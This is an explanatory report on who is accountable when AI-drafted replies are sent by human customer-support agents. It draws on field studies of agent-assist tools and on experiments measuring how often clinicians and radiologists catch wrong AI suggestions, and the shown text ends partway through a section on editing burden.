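# Accountability when human agents and AI drafts are blended in one customer support conversation

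## How does one conversation come to have both human and AI authors?

Customer support is the work of answering a firm's customers' questions and complaints, such as where a parcel is, why a login fails or whether a refund is still possible. Much of it happens in writing, by chat or email. The human agent is the person who handles the conversation for the firm, and replies go out in the firm's name. The firm does not always employ the agent, because many firms buy this labour from outside contractors.

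Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can write a plausible answer to most such questions, and firms use them in two main ways. A chatbot sends its own replies to the customer. Agent assist shows a draft reply to a human agent, who may send it, edit it or ignore it. The software usually comes from a separate company, called a vendor. Firms were using agent assist before ChatGPT existed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a system that a large American software firm introduced mostly in late 2020 and early 2021.

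### One message, from question to reply

Suppose a customer bought headphones 40 days ago and writes to ask whether she can still return them for a refund. The firm's policy allows 30 days.

On Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, a chatbot would take this question first. It looks up the order history and offers solutions from a fixed list. If that fails, the customer can go to a human agent in the same chat window, according to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Agent assist adds a box to the human agent's screen, which already has a panel with the customer's contact details, orders and earlier chats, plus a searchable library of ready-made replies.

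To fill the box, the software has to find the text that bears on the question, a step known as retrieval. Bako, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, describe it in detail for a system they built at Airbnb. The software reads the case, runs three to five searches over an index of about 2,700 pages, fetches the underlying policy articles and writes step-by-step guidance. It attaches up to 15 passages from those articles, and a separate script rejects any passage that does not match its source word for word. (The output is advice to the support specialist on how to resolve the case, so the specialist still has to write to the customer.)

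In 99.2% of 132 past cases, an AI judge found the guidance equivalent to a version that specialists had approved. The attached policy passages were enough to reconstruct the approved procedure in only 83.3% of cases, so in about one case in six, a specialist checking the advice against them would have had to look further.

The model then drafts a reply. In the Brynjolfsson study, the vendor had trained its model on the firm's past conversations, labeled by outcome and by whether a top performer had handled them. The drafts therefore drew partly on the work of the firm's best human agents, who never saw the customer in question. The system also suggested links to internal technical documents. It showed nothing where it had too little training data.

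In the running example, the draft tells the customer that she has 60 days to get a refund. This could happen in at least two ways. In one, the firm cut its refund period from 60 days to 30 but left the old article up, and the draft relied on it. Microsoft warns that drafts from its customer service product depend on high-quality, up-to-date articles, and Google Cloud's *Agent Assist documentation* describes suggestions that draw on whatever data the firm has uploaded.

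The other is invention. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that, in simulations, simpler retrieval-based systems added claims that the retrieved articles did not support in 4.8% to 6.2% of replies, while the company's full system did so in under 0.1%. The test compares replies only with the retrieved articles, so a draft that repeats an outdated page would pass.

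The human agent then decides what to do with the draft. On Taobao they can send it with one click, copy it into the chat box and revise it, or write their own reply. In Zendesk's support software, the draft appears in place of the empty text box, with a button to approve it. Webex's *Respond with confidence using suggested responses* tells human agents to review every suggestion carefully before using it. Later sections discuss how often they do so, but the Taobao figures give a first hint. On an average working day, human agents sent an unedited draft in 21.9% of their chats and an edited one in 7.0%. In the example, the human agent sends the draft unedited. The customer reads that she has 60 days to return the headphones and posts them back. A week later, the returns department refuses the refund because the policy allows 30 days.

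What the firm can find out afterwards depends on its logs, which differ a good deal between products. For suggested replies, Google Cloud's *Send feedback to Agent Assist* lists two events for the firm's software to report, which are that the suggestion appeared on the screen and that the human agent clicked it. Neither event shows how long the human agent looked at the draft before clicking, though the firm could work out the edits by comparing the draft with the message that went out. For AI-written conversation summaries, however, Google's feedback includes a start time and a submission time, so the firm can calculate how long the review took.

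Other vendors record different things. LivePerson's *Report descriptions* lists a report on feedback from human agents, including whether they used the recommended answer and whether they modified it. Microsoft's product can store suggested replies and human agents' comments on them, such as "Article is outdated", according to Microsoft's *Download Copilot transcripts and interaction data*. An administrator has to turn this storage on. If it is off, drafting still works, but the firm has no interaction history to analyse, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Copilot responses in Dynamics 365 Customer Service* (2024).

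### Four arrangements

In the headphones conversation, which is the simplest case, an AI drafts and a human sends. People and software commonly share a conversation in three other ways, which differ in who could have kept the sentence about 60 days from reaching the customer.

| Arrangement | Who chose the words | Who could have stopped them | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, a human sends | The AI, except where the human agent edits | The human agent, before anything goes out | A message from the human agent |
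| A chatbot sends, a human supervises | The AI, until the supervisor takes over | The supervisor, by taking over in time | The chatbot's messages; the supervisor is out of sight until a takeover |
| Handoff in the same window | The AI before the handoff; afterwards the human agent, perhaps with drafts | Often nobody before the handoff; the human agent after it | One continuous thread, with or without a notice of the change |
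| A human behind an AI name | The AI for routine replies, a human operator for the rest | The operator, for the messages they write | One AI character throughout |

**The AI drafts a reply and a human agent sends it.** Zendesk's help page says that approved replies are "sent under your name", and the same applies to any actions the agent approves. The customer therefore sees a message from a person. It is harder to say who chose the words once the agent has edited some of them, and it seems to matter who wrote first. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing in online mental health peer support, participants often called the work collaborative when they had first expressed what they wanted to say and then used AI to revise it. When the AI had produced most of the reply first, two of them described their own part as closer to proofreading. In agent assist, the AI normally drafts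 first.

**A chatbot replies under human supervision.** A chatbot's reply goes out unless someone intervenes, whereas an AI draft goes out only if a human agent sends it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such a system that Alibaba ran on Taobao in August 2024. Each AI-handled chat was assigned to a worker, who could watch it and take over at any point. Because these workers had other customers to serve, an algorithm also monitored the chats and alerted them to signs of trouble. No worker took over in 35% of the AI-handled chats.

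Firms can move gradually from drafting to supervision. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech did this. The software first logged what human agents did. Then it proposed each next step, and human agents accepted or corrected the ones that affected customers. A second model, trained on those decisions, then scored each proposed step, and the system carried out the high-scoring ones without human approval. The firm sets the cut-off so that human agents would have accepted, say, 90% of the steps carried out automatically. Velaro's *Agent Assist* is simpler. It can send replies automatically once the human agent has consistently approved recent suggestions and the system's confidence is high.

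Under these designs, approving a draft sends the reply and also counts as evidence that similar replies need no approval. If human agents have been rubber-stamping, which means approving drafts without checking them well enough to find an error, then the cut-off reflects their habits as much as the quality of the drafts. T-Tech's staff at least did not approve everything. They accepted only 50.81% of suggested chat messages, compared with 85% to 92% of steps such as clicking a control or transferring a chat. Rejections are also a noisy measure of draft quality. The T-Tech researchers traced 37.2% of them to personal preference or optional steps.

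**Handoff in the same window.** A handoff occurs when a conversation passes between a chatbot and a human agent. Vendors offer different ways to help the human agent catch up quickly. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin chatbot can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce lets the human agent continue in the same email thread. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), which collects these examples, notes that none of them establishes whether the human agent has understood what came before. In the refund case, if the chatbot had already promised 60 days, a human agent who skimmed the history might process the return on that basis without checking the policy.

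A less common, or at least less visible, arrangement is for a human to write under an AI's name. In *Becoming a chatbot*, Preston (2022) describes working as the human backup for Brenda, an AI product that answered questions about apartment listings. When the software went off script, an operator took over and wrote in Brenda's style, ideally without the customer noticing. The recruiter had told Preston that most people took Brenda for a human. Some customers must therefore have believed they were writing to a person, which was true only some of the time.

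### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

When the refund falls through, the customer will want to know who is responsible. "Responsible" can mean at least four different things, and the answer may differ for each.

Something is a cause of an error if the error would not have happened without it. The wrong reply has several causes: someone left the old article online, the software retrieved it, the model put it into a confident sentence, and the human agent sent it. Software can be a cause of an error just as a faulty brake can be a cause of a crash.

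Blame requires a fault, such as carelessness or a bad decision, by someone who could have acted better. Whether the human agent is to blame depends on facts that are not in the message, such as whether the current policy was on the screen, whether the firm had told its staff about the change, and how many other customers were waiting. Taobao's human agents handled an average of 2.68 chats at once. At the software firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's take-home pay, and the targets were usually for chats per hour and the share of problems resolved. A human agent who stops to look up the policy behind every draft may earn less. Some of the blame may then belong to whoever set the targets, or to whoever was supposed to maintain the articles.

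Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty. It can fall on a party that did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake. The firm is the party most likely to be liable here, although its contract with the vendor may shift some of the cost.

Accountability means being the one who must explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. It can fall to a different person than the other three do. A support manager who had never heard of this customer may still have to answer her complaint, find out why the draft included the 60-day figure and get the article removed.

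Descriptions of these systems tend not to distinguish between the four. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that human agents "remain responsible for the conversation", and Wang and colleagues write that the supervising worker "retained responsibility for service completion". Both phrases describe whose job it is to see the chat through, but not who owes the customer the price of the headphones.

Human agents were sending words they had not written long before language models, such as the ready-made replies in Taobao's library. A person can write a library reply once and have a colleague check it before thousands of customers read it. If the reply is wrong, the firm can find out who approved it. An AI, however, writes each draft for one customer seconds before it goes out. The human agent may be the first person to read it, and has only those seconds to do any checking that used to happen in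 advance.

The refund case is hard because the model wrote the sentence but cannot compensate the customer or lose its job, and it would lose nothing by apologizing. The human agent can face consequences, and their name is on the message, though they did not write the sentence. The log may show little more than the agent's click, which looks the same whether they checked the policy first or never read past the greeting.

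## What have field studies of agent assist found?

Three large studies have followed human agents as their employers introduced AI drafts. In all three, agents worked faster and customers reacted better by at least one measure. It is less clear whether agents solved a larger share of customers' problems. None of the researchers counted the false statements that reached customers, so the studies provide little direct evidence of how often replies like the one about the headphones are sent.

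### The three deployments

The earliest field study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, took place at an American software firm. Their data cover 5,172 human agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small-business owners in chats of about 40 minutes. Agents on the same team started using the agent-assist software at different times because each first had to attend a three-hour session with the vendor, only two of the vendor's employees ran these sessions, and the budget capped the number of users. In October 2020 about 5% of a typical team had access, and by January 2021 about 70% did.

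The researchers compared how agents' results changed after they got the software with how results changed among colleagues who did not yet have it. Managers decided who got it first, so access was not random. An earlier pilot assigned access at random and gave similar estimates. However, the researchers could not tell who had been in the pilot's control group, so they compared the 22 workers who received the software with colleagues who lacked it at the time.

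Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, followed a smaller group for a year, from December 2020 to November 2021. An unnamed subscription company gave its chat agents the software in batches, in random order, and told each agent only the day before. The data include 256,934 conversations, and 138 agents took part, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's research summary, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Everyone had access by the end, so the study compares agents who started earlier with those who started later.

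The Taobao experiment is the largest and has the cleanest design. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 human agents with less than a year in the job and randomly assigned 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks in January and February 2024. The two groups handled about 2.56 million chats in total. The assistant works only in the opening stage of a chat, when it shows two short lines, one with the customer's problem and one with a proposed next step, such as speeding up an exchange.

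Today's AI models write better drafts than the ones used in these studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify the software firm's model as GPT-3. The subscription company's vendor left its model unchanged throughout the study, which ended a year before ChatGPT appeared. Alibaba built its assistant in 2023 on its own Qwen models. The human agents' habits may have changed less than the software, though that is partly a guess, since better drafts could change the habits too.

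### Speed, and who gained it

At the software firm, human agents had been resolving about two problems an hour. With drafts they resolved 0.30 more, a gain of 15%. Most of the gain came from speed, as the average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead based the estimate on when each agent's team first got the software, the estimated effect on the resolution rate was larger, which raised the hourly gain to 0.55 problems.

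At the subscription company, human agents with AI drafts replied 22% faster. The time savings on Taobao were much smaller. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by about three seconds and shortened the whole chat, which averages nearly eight minutes, by about six seconds.

These Taobao figures are averages for all agents who had the assistant, including those who ignored it. Because Alibaba assigned access at random, Ni and colleagues could also estimate the effect of using it. They scaled up the difference between the two groups based on how much access raised use. By that estimate, an agent who went from never using the drafts to using them in every chat would identify problems 32% faster and finish chats 4% sooner.

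Inexperienced and less skilled agents gained the most. At the software firm, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Agents with two months' experience and AI drafts did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no drafts. At the subscription company, AI assistance was estimated to cut reply time by about 70% for a hypothetical agent on their first day.

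A likely reason is that the drafts drew partly on top performers' chats, so they pass on what good agents know. A novice who has never handled a wage garnishment can draw on the experience of someone who has. This means the agents who gain the most from drafts are often those who know the firm's policies least well. A new agent who relies on a draft for the refund period is poorly placed to notice if it is wrong.

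### How human agents treated the drafts

At the software firm, human agents followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average, and the middle half of agents followed between 23% and 50%. The vendor counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Agents with more than a year of experience initially followed fewer suggestions than newcomers (30% against 37%), but both groups came to follow more, and the gap closed within five months.

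Zhang and Narayandas used a stricter definition, counting a draft as adopted only if the reply contained it word for word. Adoption rose by about half a percentage point for every ten conversations an agent had already handled that day. The researchers suggest that tired agents rely more on the AI. Adoption fell by about two percentage points when the customer had just dealt with a chatbot that failed to understand them. The agents may have lost some confidence in AI, or they may have thought the customer had had enough of machines, but the researchers could not tell which from their data.

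If the first explanation is right, Zhang and Narayandas propose that companies remind agents of the AI's superior performance when this happens. But their study did not measure whether the drafts were true, so it cannot show that agents were wrong to hesitate. An agent who becomes warier of the next draft after reading a chatbot's muddled answers may be reviewing it as they should.

On Taobao, human agents sent unedited drafts about three times as often as edited ones on an average working day. When every chat is counted equally, the ratio is closer to four to one, with agents sending an unedited draft in 17.1% of chats and an edited one in 4.4%. The unedited share rose steadily over the four weeks, while the edited share stayed about the same.

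Agents varied widely in how often they used the assistant. Nearly 18% of those with access never used it, and about 6% used it in every chat. In the chats with timing data, agents took roughly six to eight seconds to accept or reject a suggestion. That is enough time to read two short lines and compare them with what the customer wrote, but probably not enough to open a policy article. An agent who sent a draft unedited may still have checked it, since a correct draft needs no changes.

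The agents' accounts of their habits do not quite match the logs. In an anonymous survey that Alibaba ran five months later, two-thirds of 834 respondents said they tended to follow the assistant when busy. During the experiment, however, agents used drafts slightly less often when they had more chats open. Their habits may have changed by then, or they may have misremembered.

#### When the drafts disappeared

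Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software failures to study what human agents could do without AI help. On a normal day, the system made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats. On September 10, 2020, an engineer at the vendor crashed it during a load test, and that share rose to almost 100%.

When the software was down, human agents who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they saw any AI drafts. Agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the drafts closely from the start, while those who had often ignored them showed none, even after months of access.

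The researchers take this as evidence that agents learned from the drafts rather than merely copying them. The evidence is reasonable but noisy, because outages were rare and not random, and chat length was the only outcome available for individual chats. Chat length also doesn't show whether agents learned the policies well enough to spot a wrong draft, since an agent who had absorbed only the phrasing and the order of questions from hundreds of drafts would still work faster during an outage.

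### Happier customers, same problems

Customers at the software firm were noticeably politer to human agents who had AI drafts. They also asked for a manager about a quarter less often, down from roughly 6% of chats. But scores did not change on the firm's satisfaction survey, which asks customers after a chat whether they would recommend the agent.

Customers' mood also improved at the subscription company. Zhang and Narayandas scored the sentiment of each customer's last message, adjusting for the sentiment of the first. Access to drafts raised the score by 0.45 on a scale with a maximum of 2. Other estimation methods gave gains between 0.28 and 0.46.

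To find out why, the researchers had a language model label whether each of the human agents' messages expressed empathy, gave information or offered a solution. Agents with drafts did more of all three, and the increase was largest for empathy. Controlling for these labels shrank the estimated effect of the AI on sentiment by about two-thirds. An increase in empathy was associated with a 0.38-point rise in sentiment, compared with 0.08 points for a comparable increase in solutions. However, the solution label only records whether a message offers a solution, not whether the solution works.

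The limits of kind wording are clearest in repeat complaints. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries. The AI traced the problem to a newly opened fulfillment center, and the human agent could explain this and offer credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution" and asked what the company would do about the cause. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says that sentiment barely improved in repeat complaints. The contrast is less stark in the regression in the article's appendix, where the gain is about 0.26 for repeat complaints and 0.41 when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, and the estimate for repeat complaints is imprecise.

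When a chatbot failed a customer and a human agent with AI drafts took over and answered very quickly, some customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved sentiment in these conversations. The human agent bore the consequences of the chatbot's mistake, and a firm that judged agents by reply time alone would have rewarded them for replying too quickly.

The difference between the two kinds of outcome was clearest on Taobao. Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and using it in every chat would raise it by an estimated 0.18. The share of dissatisfied customers also fell. But 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and access had no detectable effect on that rate. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect much bigger than half a percentage point in either direction.

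Ni and colleagues attribute the gap to the platform's rules. Alibaba's procedures set out what a human agent may offer, and they did not change during the experiment. If a customer wants a refund that the rules forbid, better drafts can help the agent refuse sooner and more pleasantly, but the agent must still refuse. Some customers will return because the permitted answer was not enough.

When human agents used the assistant, customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and gave more brief replies such as "okay" or "got it". Ni and colleagues see this as less work for the customer, and often it must be. It may also mean that some wrong diagnoses go uncorrected, though the study does not test this. A photograph or a long description can reveal that the first diagnosis was wrong, and a customer who is only asked to confirm what the agent proposes has fewer chances to correct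 it.

### Why did the best agents do worse?

In two of the studies, drafts seem to have made the strongest human agents slightly or considerably worse. At the software firm, resolution rates and customer satisfaction scores fell slightly for the most skilled fifth of agents. On Taobao, access to the assistant lowered the top-rated fifth's ratings by an estimated 0.28 points, and the share of their customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. That share did not change for the other four groups.

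Good agents may come to send mediocre drafts instead of writing better replies themselves, because accepting a draft takes less effort. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this possibility seriously. In their study, the top agents followed drafts more and more, at the same pace as everyone else, although the drafts did not make them more productive and may have lowered the quality of their work.

Ni and colleagues reject that explanation for Taobao. The top fifth of agents used drafts in 18% of their chats, against 39% for the bottom fifth, and were about as selective as other groups in which drafts they used. In the later survey, high performers also rated the assistant's suggestions lower. They decided on a draft about as quickly as everyone else, so they did not appear to lose time double-checking. The researchers found no sign that top agents had received harder cases or worse AI diagnoses.

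The researchers' preferred explanation is that the assistant disrupted how top performers juggled several customers. When these agents used drafts, the opening stage of the chat did not slow down, but the later stages, when the assistant was no longer involved, did. The researchers estimate that these agents spent 24% more time away in other chats, and that their replies took about 16% longer while they were carrying out the solution and 17% longer at the closing stage. About half of their switches were to the opening stage of another chat, where the assistant offers drafts. Their customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes, which could happen if an agent had left them waiting or closed the chat too soon.

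This fits together well, but Ni and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The study did not randomly assign agents to switch between chats, and the estimated increase in time away is only weakly significant.

Luck may also explain some of the fall in ratings. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so an agent could land in the top fifth partly through a lucky month and then get lower ratings later. Similarly, some agents in the bottom fifth would improve even without the assistant. Comparing each group with similar agents in the control group would remove this effect, but the published regressions list no separate trend for each performance group. Their estimates are also close to the raw changes. The bottom fifth's average rating rose by 0.80 points during the experiment, and the assistant's estimated effect on them is 0.81. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this effect at the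 software firm and found no strong evidence of it. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the slower replies late in a chat.

Top agents in the Taobao evidence ignored most drafts, so over-reliance is an unlikely cause of their overall decline. The evidence does not show how carefully they read the drafts they sent. An agent who is skeptical of AI and ignores four drafts out of five can still send the fifth without checking the refund period.

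### What the outcomes leave out

These measures can miss an error like the one in the headphones conversation, because the returns department doesn't refuse the refund until a week after the customer has posted the headphones back.

| Measure | Where researchers used it | How the wrong reply would probably score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Well: a short chat that ends with a clear answer |
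| Sentiment of the customer's last message | Zhang and Narayandas | Well: she has just heard good news |
| Rating after the chat | Ni and colleagues | Well, for the same reason |
| Return with the same problem within three days | Ni and colleagues | Well: she does not yet know that anything is wrong |

Correctly telling the customer that the refund period ended ten days ago might score worse on every outcome in the table. She could be annoyed, argue, give one star and come back the next day to try another agent. An assistant that made more promises the firm could not keep might therefore look like an improvement for a while. There is no evidence that this happened in any of the three deployments, but these outcomes could not have revealed it.

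The flat return rate on Taobao does not rule out errors either. Customers come back for many reasons, including slow sellers and rules they dislike, so a modest rise in false statements could easily go unnoticed. The rate also might not show an improvement if the drafts corrected some mistakes that human agents used to make.

The closest thing to an accuracy check is Ni and colleagues' comparison of the problem named in the AI's suggestion with the category the human agent recorded when the chat ended. Agents used the draft in 22.8% of chats when the two matched and in 19.1% when they did not. This looks worrying, because agents accepted apparently mistaken diagnoses almost as often as good ones. The gap was about the same for strong and weak agents, so experience does not seem to have helped much.

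But the measure is crude. The researchers sorted suggestions by keywords and, except on a customer's first contact, counted a generic line such as "How may I help you?" as a mismatch, although it is harmless to send. The human agent also chose the final category after seeing the AI's suggestion, which may have influenced the choice. And the measure doesn't check whether the details are right. The draft about the headphones would pass because both it and the customer's question concern a refund.

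Companies do test the software's accuracy by itself. Recent examples are LinkedIn's simulations and Airbnb's comparison with approved guidance, both described in the previous section. Those tests score the AI's output before a human agent can correct it or make it worse. The sent-error rate, the share of all drafts that are wrong and still reach the customer, depends on both the AI's output and what the agent does with it. The closest measurements of this rate come from clinicians' replies to patients, not from customer support.

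A support firm could use its existing technology to measure how often agents send AI drafts that contradict the returns policy. Someone who knows the policy would compare a random sample of drafts with the messages customers received, and mark every sent draft that contradicted the policy in force that day.

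## How often do reviewers catch a wrong draft?

In the most direct test, doctors missed about two-thirds of the wrong drafts when reviewing AI-written replies to patients. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects or blocks before sending. Researchers have to know which drafts are wrong to measure it, and the simplest way is to plant the errors themselves. Nobody appears to have published such a test with customer support staff. The direct measurements come mostly from clinicians, who do a similar job on a similar screen. A patient writes through a hospital's online portal, an AI drafts a reply, and a doctor or nurse can edit and send it.

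### Four wrong drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts and published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians edited the drafts and sent them to fictitious patients.

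Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

The 20 physicians caught about one-third of the errors on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only five flagged the problem with the child's reply. One physician corrected all four wrong drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one that was still wrong.

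These errors take different kinds of checking to catch. A physician can spot the typo just by reading the draft. The vaccination advice looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the guidance has changed, so it is the closest match to the 60-day refund period in the headphones example. To catch the errors about the blood clot and the sick child, the physician has to work out from the patient's message what might be wrong, then notice that the draft never mentions it. Most physicians missed all of these errors, including the typo.

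Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the incorrect drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A firm that treats an edit as proof of checking would count those replies as checked.

In a survey afterwards, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted them. Most of the drafts were fine, and the physicians could not count errors they had not noticed against the AI.

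The study is small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The choice of errors matters at least as much, because a different set of four errors might have been much easier or harder to spot. All 20 physicians also worked from drafts, so the result doesn't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply.

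The simulation could have raised or lowered the catch rate. A physician may take less care when no real patient can be harmed, or more care when researchers have asked for a review. In a real clinic, the physician may also know the patient.

Errors were planted in 22% of the drafts, which seems high. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report that two versions of an automated checker flagged 20% and 22% of 1,570 real drafts from Stanford's health system. A physician found errors in 57 of 100 drafts, but the researchers had chosen that sample to include many that the checker had flagged. They also defined errors broadly enough to include a lack of empathy or a message that was too short. So 22% is not extreme for flaws of any kind, but it is probably high for dangerous ones. If errors were rarer, physicians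 might be less watchful, and then a catch rate of one-third would be too optimistic for routine work.

The sent-error rate also depends on the share of drafts with planted errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, so about 15% of all drafts in the exercise were wrong and still went out. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because it would have halved if the researchers had planted two errors instead of four and the physicians had checked equally well.

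### Replies that drift toward the draft

An older experiment tested how clinicians' replies change when they edit a draft instead of writing from scratch. In 2023, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six radiation oncologists in Boston to answer questions from simulated cancer patients. GPT-4 wrote the 100 cases, and an oncologist checked them for realism. The six doctors first wrote replies as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them acceptable to send.

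The doctors found the drafts acceptable without editing 58% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. In 11 of 156 assessments, or about 7%, they judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm if left unedited, and in one they saw a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or conveyed it badly.

These figures describe the drafts rather than the doctors' ability to catch errors. The doctors identified the risks, so the 7% excludes any that they all missed.

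The replies doctors wrote unaided averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content into categories, such as telling the patient to come in or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The edited replies differed clearly in content from the unaided ones, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the edited replies and the drafts. The drafts were less likely than the unaided replies to tell patients to come in for an evaluation, and more likely to offer education and advice on self-care.

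The doctors also agreed with one another more when they edited AI drafts than when they wrote replies from scratch. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

This need not make the replies worse. A doctor who writes only 34 words may leave out useful advice that the draft includes, and patients may benefit from more consistent answers. But an edited reply is not an independent second opinion. In the headphones example, ten human agents answering from memory might give several different refund periods, and a manager might notice the disagreement. If all ten edited the same draft, most might tell customers 60 days.

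### Does expertise protect the reviewer?

Experiments in radiology have tested how much a wrong suggestion can influence an expert. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

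*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans from 20 cases, which each reader read with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. The table shows the effect of wrong suggestions in both experiments.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable: no AI → false AI finding |
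|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. On the brain scans, the most experienced readers did not change how often they called a scan unremarkable, but that result comes from 30 readings. Experience seems to help, but how much is uncertain. Neither experiment involved writing to anyone, and rating something on a scale is a narrower judgment than deciding whether a whole paragraph is fit to send.

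*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results for people reviewing cases that a court can decide because one side never responded. Reviewers who saw AI recommendations caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally performed better than either unaided people or the AI alone. They checked each case against separate legal requirements, which may make a mistake easier to find than it is in a fluent reply. The study counted a mistake as over-reliance only if an assisted reviewer followed the AI where unassisted reviewers had judged the requirement correctly. By that measure, over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, though it appeared across requirements.

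### In real clinics, few drafts and many edits

Clinicians in the live pilots ignored most drafts, although the experiments might suggest that doctors send whatever the AI writes. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. In primary care, the rate was 44% for clinical pharmacists and 15% for physicians and advanced practice staff.

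*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that clinic staff in Colorado used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the share of drafts used at NYU rose from 12% in October 2023 to about 20% by August 2024.

Clinicians who started from a draft often rewrote it. Only 5 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians in the Colorado survey agreed that significant edits were rarely needed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites another pilot in which clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need for edits in live use.

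Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they kept almost none of it. In the remaining 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, they typically kept most of the draft's wording. The researchers say their findings imply safe use, but their measures (how often clinicians used drafts, how much they changed and how long they took) don't show whether the replies were correct.

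Clinicians who use AI drafts in live practice also seem more skeptical than the physicians in the Biro exercise. In Colorado, 12 of the 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians agreed that the drafts carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information. Nurses were more confident, with 8 of 12 agreeing, perhaps because they received simpler messages.

The NYU researchers estimated that reviewing a draft as well as the patient's message more than doubled the reading time. According to Hu and colleagues, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that San Diego physicians with drafts spent longer reading than those without, and no less time replying. The Stanford and Dutch hospital studies also found no significant time savings, although the Stanford clinicians reported a lighter mental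 load.

#### How much editing should a draft need?

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate the editing burden. They trained and tested drafting models on data from about 146,000 patient conversations at a large academic hospital. For the main tests, clinicians replied to a few hundred messages without seeing an AI draft. A language model then compared each AI draft with the clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

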